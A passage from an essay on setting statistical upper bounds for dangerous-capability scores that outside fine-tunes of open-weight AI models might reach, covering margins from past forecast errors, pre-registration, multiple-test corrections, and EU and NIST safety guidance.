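$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma\,T}.$$

With a starting rate of 5% and $\gamma = 0.05$, the right-hand side is $20/T$. The failure rate is certain to be within 5 percentage points of the target after 400 releases, but after 20 releases the guarantee allows any failure rate. Stock prices, one of the cases Gibbs and Candès tested, provide a new outcome every trading day, whereas a large AI developer may release a few open-weight models a year.

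The rule also needs more data than a developer is likely to have. A finite margin at 99.75% requires 399 past errors. With fewer, the margin becomes infinite after the first failure, which in effect rules out any release. A smaller step avoids this, but the developer then learns very slowly. With $\gamma = 0.005$, one failure lowers the target rate only to 4.5%, and 22 past errors are enough for the next bound.

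Outcomes also arrive late. If the claim covers 12 months, the developer can't record a success until a year has passed, and it may have released several more models by then. It can record a failure as soon as somebody publishes a score above the bound, so it should adjust the margin for failures immediately. It can also state bounds for three and six months alongside the 12-month one. If the three-month bound fails, the developer has good reason to raise the margin for the next release before the year ends.

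The bigger weakness comes from unpublished results. The rule counts a bound as successful if no public result has exceeded it, and then shrinks the next margin. If only one in three failures becomes public, the rule will settle at a public failure rate of 5% when the true rate is 15%. A developer can reduce this bias by commissioning its own fine-tunes of old releases each year, using the newest methods, and counting those results as outcomes too.

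A guarantee about the long-run average is also poorly suited to releases that nobody can undo. The rule compensates for a failed bound by making later bounds more conservative, but that does nothing about the weights already in circulation. This is a sensible way to learn from mistakes across an industry, though the developer still needs a reason to think that the bound for any one release will hold.

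With few outcomes, simply adding each new error to the record and recalculating the margin may be more useful. Suppose a developer has 19 past errors, the largest of which is 20 points, and the next model's best fine-tune exceeds its forecast by 28 points. The 95% margin immediately becomes 28 points. This method responds to surprises about as quickly as possible, although it cannot anticipate them.

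### If progress speeds up

The errors in the record may come from years of slower progress. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the results since GPT-3.5, leaving out one internal model. Loss on OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The factor depends on the fit, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

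The pretraining loss measures how good new base models are, while a release bound concerns weights that stay the same, so the sevenfold speedup does not by itself make margins from past errors useless, as it would if everything about AI had sped up that much. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning stage. Better pretraining could still raise the ceiling of old weights indirectly. Outsiders could apply some of the new methods in continued pretraining, as Cursor did with older methods, or use stronger models to write training data. Better pretraining would also spoil any forecast that predicts a new model's ceiling from its compute, because the same compute would now produce a better model.

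The slow period in OpenAI's data is the more worrying part for a release claim. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The methods an outsider can apply to a finished model improved quickly even though pretraining progress was slow. If a developer had published weights as good as GPT-4's in 2023, the methods of late 2025 might have improved them greatly, and a margin based on one year of fine-tuning in 2023 would have been far too small.

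The two models may not share weights, so this is not a true hindcast. During the period, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, which may have distorted the comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI had little test data.

People also disagree about the recent acceleration. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the most natural explanation is a one-off catch-up, in which OpenAI, after failing for two years to scale up its pretraining, solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the loss would fall quickly for a while and then return to roughly its old pace. This gives a developer setting margins little reassurance, because a single jump is enough to break a bound.

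Direct measures of capability have sped up much less. Techkoll reports that two indices combining many benchmarks, one from the research group Epoch AI and one from METR, show no break in trend where the loss does. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, which affects benchmark scores but not the loss. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a smaller acceleration at Anthropic, with an uncertain cause.

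The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this is the same acceleration OpenAI went through in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Progress at each company roughly doubled in speed once, at different times. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused both accelerations, outside fine-tuners may see the same doubling even later, as they learn the same methods. Their past gains would then be an especially poor guide to future ones.

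The effect may also be limited to certain skills. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no speed-up on a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such tasks. Developers have trained heavily on programming with tools, which is close to hacking. A developer should therefore expect its forecast errors to grow sooner for hacking than for an area that nobody is training for.

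The invented record has an average rise of 10 points and a standard deviation of 6. If fine-tuning progress doubles in speed and the gains double with it, the average becomes 20 and the standard deviation 12. Even this doubling would make the old margin of 21.2 points fail about 46% of the time, up from 5%.

A simple stress test is to treat faster progress as extra time. If methods now improve $k$ times as fast as they did when the errors arose, the margin for a 12-month claim should be based on past errors over $12k$ months. If the record doesn't go back that far, the developer has to assume how errors grow. The table applies two assumptions to a 12-month margin of 20 points. Errors grow with the square root of time if an improvement is as likely to be followed by a lull as by another improvement, and in proportion to time if progress is steady.

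| Speed-up | Past errors needed for a 12-month claim | Margin, square-root growth | Margin, proportional growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 20 | 20 |
| 1.9 times | 23 months | 28 | 38 |
| 7.1 times | 85 months | 53 | 142 |

On Terminal-Bench, Kimi K2.5's gain grew by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7 while the time since release roughly doubled. This growth lies between the two assumptions, but it comes from only one model. A margin of 142 points on a test with a maximum score of 100 means that past errors cannot support a claim about a period that long.

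A factor of about two is the more reasonable basis for a margin, since it comes from measured capabilities and seems to have occurred at two companies. The sevenfold figure belongs in a published sensitivity check, because nobody yet knows how much of it will apply to old weights. The developer can instead keep the margin smaller by making a claim that covers a shorter period. If progress has become 1.9 times as fast, errors from 12 past months cover about six months now, or about seven weeks if it has become 7.1 times as fast.

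## How would a defensible claim read, and what are the objections?

Consider again the developer that forecasts a ceiling of 48 points on a test of hacking skill and has set its level of concern at 70. Suppose it has 24 comparable open-weight releases, each from a different family and more than a year old. For each release, an outside laboratory has found the best fine-tune published in the first 12 months and has made some of its own using the methods of the time. The developer subtracts its hindcast for each release from that release's best score.

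With 24 errors, the rank rule sets the 95% margin at the error of rank $\lceil 25 \times 0.95 \rceil = 24$, which is the largest. If that is 17 points, the bound is $48 + 17 = 65$. The full statement might read:

> With 95% confidence, no fine-tune of this model that the outside laboratory finds or makes within 12 months of release will score above 65 on version 2 of the hacking test, with 12 attempts per task. The claim covers supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, continued pretraining, merging and any new method, at a total cost of up to $5 million. It does not cover systems in which a more capable model does part of the work. The bound is the forecast score of 48 plus a margin of 17, which is the forecasting method's largest error on the 24 earlier releases in the attached list. The laboratory will report after 3, 6 and 12 months. If any fine-tune scores above 65, the developer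 will publish the result within a week, warn the hosting sites and agencies in the attached plan, and release no more weights until it has recalculated the margin.

Every item is there because a developer could otherwise explain away a bad result.

| If the claim doesn't name | The developer could later argue that |
|---|---|
| The test and its rules | The high score came from an easier version or from extra attempts |
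| The recipe classes | It never meant that kind of training |
| The budget | The other team spent too much to count |
| The period | The claim had already expired |
| The coverage level | It had only called a high score unlikely |
| The reference releases | A different set of past models was the relevant one |
| The exclusions | This case was an obvious exception |
| The response | It had not promised to do anything |

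For its own decision, the developer should add a separate allowance of, say, 3 points for fine-tunes that the laboratory misses, and compare the resulting 68 with the level of concern. Since the additions total 20 points, this developer could release any comparable model whose forecast is below 50.

### Three tests at once

Suppose the developer also wants bounds for biology and chemistry from the same 24 releases. Each bound can fail with a probability of up to 1/25, or 4%, which is low enough to claim 95% confidence in each one separately. But the chance that at least one of the three fails could be as high as 12%, so the developer can't claim 95% confidence that all three hold.

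The standard remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the permitted failure rate by the number of tests. For 95% confidence in all three bounds together, each may fail with a probability of only $0.05/3 = 1/60$. The largest of $n$ past errors fails with a probability of up to $1/(n+1)$, so the developer needs

$$\frac{1}{n+1} \le \frac{1}{60}, \quad\text{or}\quad n \ge 59.$$

(Wilks's formula also gave 59, but that is a coincidence.)

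Bonferroni covers the worst case, in which no two bounds fail together. Real failures would probably overlap, since a recipe that works surprisingly well for hacking may work well for other skills too. The developer can therefore record only the largest of the three errors for each past release. The largest of the resulting 24 numbers is a margin that holds for all three tests at once with 96% confidence. If the largest errors were 17 points in hacking, 12 in biology and 18 in chemistry, every test would get a margin of 18. The hacking bound would rise by one point, to 66, while the biology margin would be six points larger than the largest biology error. When errors on one test are usually much larger than on another, the developer should first divide each error by a typical error for that test, set beforehand from other data.

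### Counting the same error twice

The 17 points already include the gap the developer found by leaving out a recipe class and the margin for a new model family, so adding either one for caution would count it twice. Each past error reflects the recipes the forecaster hadn't thought of, the peculiarities of that family, a year of progress and the noise in the test.

Suppose forecast errors centre on zero and come from two independent sources, with untried recipes contributing a standard deviation of 6 points and family differences contributing 8. The total error then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{6^2 + 8^2} = 10$, and the 95% margin is 16.5 points. Separate 95% margins for the two sources would be 9.9 and 13.2 points. If the developer added both to the 16.5-point margin, the result would be a margin of almost 40 points and a bound of 88. The developer would call this a 95% bound, although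 the ceiling would exceed it only about once in 25,000 releases.

An addition makes sense only for something past releases could not have shown. The allowance for fine-tunes that the laboratory missed is one example, because those were missing from the old outcomes too. A new architecture is another, but the developer should add only the resulting increase in the margin. If it thinks the new design doubles the family part from 8 points to 16, the total standard deviation rises to 17.1 and the margin to 28.1, so it should add about 12 points to the original margin. Adding the whole 26-point margin for the new family part would again count the ordinary family differences twice.

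### Fixing the method first

A developer that picks its reference releases after seeing the errors can make the bound much lower. Suppose it excludes five of the 24 as not comparable, for reasons that may each sound reasonable, and these happen to be the five with the largest errors. The remaining 19 are just enough for a nominal 95% bound. But the margin is now the 19th smallest of the original 24 errors, and a new release's error will stay within that only 19 times in 25, or 76% of the time.

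The remedy is *pre-registration*. The developer publishes a document with its forecasting formula, list of past releases, test version, coverage level and level of concern before it calculates any errors or tests the new model. If some of this is too sensitive to publish, the developer can give the document to an outside reviewer and publish its cryptographic hash, a short code that anyone with the document can recompute later to check that it hasn't changed.

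In its review of gpt-oss, METR says a developer should ideally pre-register its danger thresholds by publishing them once and not changing them for each new model. That is difficult when new tests keep appearing, so METR suggests a compromise in which the developer updates the thresholds regularly but shows each update to the public or to outside reviewers before running any test that relies on it. OpenAI's internal thresholds for gpt-oss, which it did not share with METR, met neither standard.

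Someone other than the developer should also decide whether the bound held. A single result is weaker evidence about a method than results from many releases, because even a bad method produces bounds that usually hold. If developers across the industry state 20 independent 95% bounds, about one should fail, and the chance of four or more failures is under 2%, so four failures would be good evidence that the margins are too small.

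Counting only how often a fine-tune beats the stated bound would favour a developer that always states a bound of 100. The scorer should therefore use a pinball loss that penalises each point the best fine-tune scores above the bound 19 times as heavily as each point below it. If the best fine-tune scores 55, a bound of 65 gets a penalty of 10 and a bound of 100 gets 45. If it scores 70, the penalties are 95 and 30.

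### What the EU and NIST ask for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale cyberattacks and biological weapons. Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code drafted by independent experts. Its safety chapter, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), comes close to requiring the kind of margin described here. Measure 4.1 requires signatories to include a "safety margin" when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for uncertainty in the assessment, for example "under-elicitation of model evaluations or historical accuracy of similar assessments". Under-elicitation means failing to bring out everything the model can do, for instance because the evaluators missed a good fine-tuning recipe. The measure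 also mentions capability improvements after the assessment.

A developer with a record of past forecast errors would therefore have a good way to satisfy Measure 4.1. But the Code doesn't specify the margin's size, its coverage level or how to calculate it. It even lets companies express the risk itself in words such as "moderate". A company could probably comply by choosing a margin intuitively and explaining why it seemed appropriate.

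*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST in draft for public comment, suggests a "margin of safety" between a developer's estimate of the risk and the real risk. The margin could allow for people learning how to augment the model after release. NIST also recommends fine-tuning the model to get the highest possible test scores and taking into account whether attackers could spend more than the evaluators did.

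| | EU Code | NIST draft |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | Required, with no size or coverage level | Suggested, and larger for severe or uncertain risks |
| Elicitation, including fine-tuning | Must at least match what relevant misusers could do | Recommended, with an adjustment for better-resourced attackers |
| Past accuracy | An example of what the margin should reflect | Suggests comparing past predictions with the real impact of similar models |
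| Later changes | The developer lists conditions that would undermine its reasoning, and updates its report if one occurs | The developer updates its estimates as evidence arrives |
| Publication | Report to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary only where necessary | Regular public reports |

NIST's suggestion about past accuracy concerns real-world impact, which is harder to measure than a test score but closer to what a regulator cares about. The EU's rule on later changes is more useful for open weights. It requires a company to update its report if further post-training, new tools or more inference compute materially change what the model can do. A fine-tune that exceeds a stated bound would be an obvious reason to update.

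CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that requiring companies to define their risk levels in advance stops them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. The requirement makes this harder, but a company can still revise its framework if it records the change and the reason. CSET also criticises the limited publication, which leaves outsiders with little to check. A researcher who wanted to score the margin a year later might not be able to see it, although the AI Office would.

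Many of the companies that matter here haven't signed *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The European Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Google and Mistral AI, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Thinking Machines, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek are not on the list. The AI Act can still apply to them, but they would have to show compliance in some other way.

### Too wide or too precise?

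Some people will object that an honest bound is too wide to be useful. The bound in the example is still useful, because 65 is below 70. For a model with a new architecture, or a claim that covers several years, the bound might well be 95 on a 100-point test. The developer would then know that its evidence cannot rule out a dangerous fine-tune, which is worth knowing before an irreversible step. Publishing only the forecast of 48 would not reduce that uncertainty.

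A shorter period would lower the bound. If the largest three-month error in the record is 9 points, the three-month bound is 57. But the weights will still be available after three months, so the three-month bound is a poor reason to release a model whose 12-month bound is 80.

The opposite objection, that 24 cases can't justify a figure like 95%, is stronger. One old release can change the decision. If the largest past error had been 23 points, the bound would have been 71, and the developer would have held the model back. There is also a 29% chance ($0.95^{24}$) that the largest of 24 errors covers less than 95% of future releases.

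No one has published 24 suitable outcomes for a dangerous skill, either. A developer with six could still use the largest error, but would have to call it an 86% bound. It should publish all six errors so that readers can see whether the largest is an outlier and recalculate the bound without it. Even an 86% bound is better than calling the risk "not likely", as Thinking Machines did for Inkling. NIST has complained in a later document that some benchmark results are presented without even basic error bars.

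### Harmless releases

A rule that rarely lets through a dangerous model will hold back many harmless ones. Suppose the level of concern is 70 points, and forecast errors follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 10. If a developer forecasts a ceiling of 60 for its next model, the 95% upper bound is about 76, so the developer holds the model back. But the ceiling has only a 16% chance of passing 70, so out of 100 such models, the rule would hold back about 84 that would never have reached the level of concern.

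Whether this is too cautious depends on how much worse it is to release a model that passes 70 than to hold back one that doesn't. If it is 19 times as bad, releasing all 100 would mean a loss of $16 \times 19 = 304$ units, and holding them all back would mean a loss of 84. If it is only five times as bad, the loss from releasing them would be 80, and the developer should go ahead. People who think the rule blocks too much should argue for a lower coverage level, since a 95% bound already implies a ratio of about 19, rather than shrink the margin and keep the 95% label.

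A developer can hold back the weights and still offer the model through its own servers. NIST suggests doing this first, to learn about a model's effects before anyone can download it. Samwald and colleagues also list staged access among their safety measures. A few months of this would give the developer time to try more recipes, which might lower its forecast from 60 to 50 or raise it.

The rule would not apply to most open models. The EU's safety obligations apply by default to models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, and the Code's drafters assumed that these obligations would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. A small research model could skip the exercise unless light testing showed something worrying.

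### Comparing with other models instead

A developer might ask why it needs a level of concern if it can show that its model adds little to what people can already download. NIST is sympathetic to this view. According to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft of the guidelines puts more stress on "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds to what already exists.

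Under the EU Code (Samwald et al.), a comparison can also reduce a company's duties, but the conditions are strict. The company may treat its model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, the new model's scores on relevant benchmarks are not materially higher, and no known difference between the models would materially increase the risk. The company must also leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and for what it doesn't know about the reference model. It could calculate this margin from past errors in predicting the difference between two models.

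The reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, or have passed a full risk assessment. This limits the gradual drift that can build up over a series of relative claims. The company must also know enough about the reference model's design and abilities. It can assume that it does for its own models, but downloading a rival's weights may not be enough, because the company can't tell from them how the rival trained the model or what its worst-case tests found.

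If the new model is slightly stronger than any other, the developer still has to judge whether the total risk is acceptable.

### Scores and harm

A bound on a test score still doesn't bound harm. NIST notes that attacks usually require a chain of tasks, and that AI helps with only some of them. A would-be attacker may also need equipment, materials and a way to deliver a weapon. NIST's later *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every goal of an evaluation.

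The choice of test can reduce this problem. NIST's draft distinguishes tests that closely match the harmful task from tests of a single step and tests that are easier than that task. The last two kinds suit an upper bound. Suppose an attacker depends on the model for all five steps of an attack. The chance of completing the attack cannot be higher than the chance of completing its hardest step. If a release bound shows that no fine-tuned model will complete that step more than 5% of the time, the whole attack will succeed at most 5% of the time, however good the model is at the other four. A bound of 65% on one step would be much less reassuring. The argument fails if the attacker can hire somebody to do the hardest step, or can easily retry it until it works.

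For other tests, the developer has to justify the level of concern with evidence from outside the test. NIST suggests comparing test results with what similar models have done in real use. If models that scored 60 have been available for a year and investigators have found no serious attacks that depended on them, that supports a level above 60, but only weakly, because attackers may need more time or may have hidden their use of AI. Without such a comparison, the level of 70 is a guess, and a careful margin below it can make the whole claim look more scientific than it is.

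### When the bound fails

Suppose the laboratory correctly reports in month four that a fine-tune has scored 66. The warning may still seem useless. Samwald and colleagues include withdrawal and recall among the steps a company may have to take, but these would do little about weights people have already downloaded.

A warning can still help other people prepare. Software companies can look for the kinds of flaw the fine-tune exploits and fix them first. If the skill is biological, companies that make DNA to order can screen customers and sequences more strictly. Hosting sites can remove the dangerous fine-tune. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that governments can still act at certain chokepoints after the weights are released.

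The five points between the bound and the level of concern can also leave some time to respond. If progress comes in small steps, a score of 66 proves the claim wrong before the model reaches 70. But progress may come in larger steps. Cursor's second fine-tune of Kimi K2.5 scored 7.6 points higher on Terminal-Bench than its first had two months earlier. A jump of that size could take a model from 64 to about 72 between two of the laboratory's reports.

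The failure matters most for unreleased models. If the developer was about to publish the weights of a stronger successor, it could still keep them on its own servers. Other developers using the same reference releases would learn that their margins are probably too small too.
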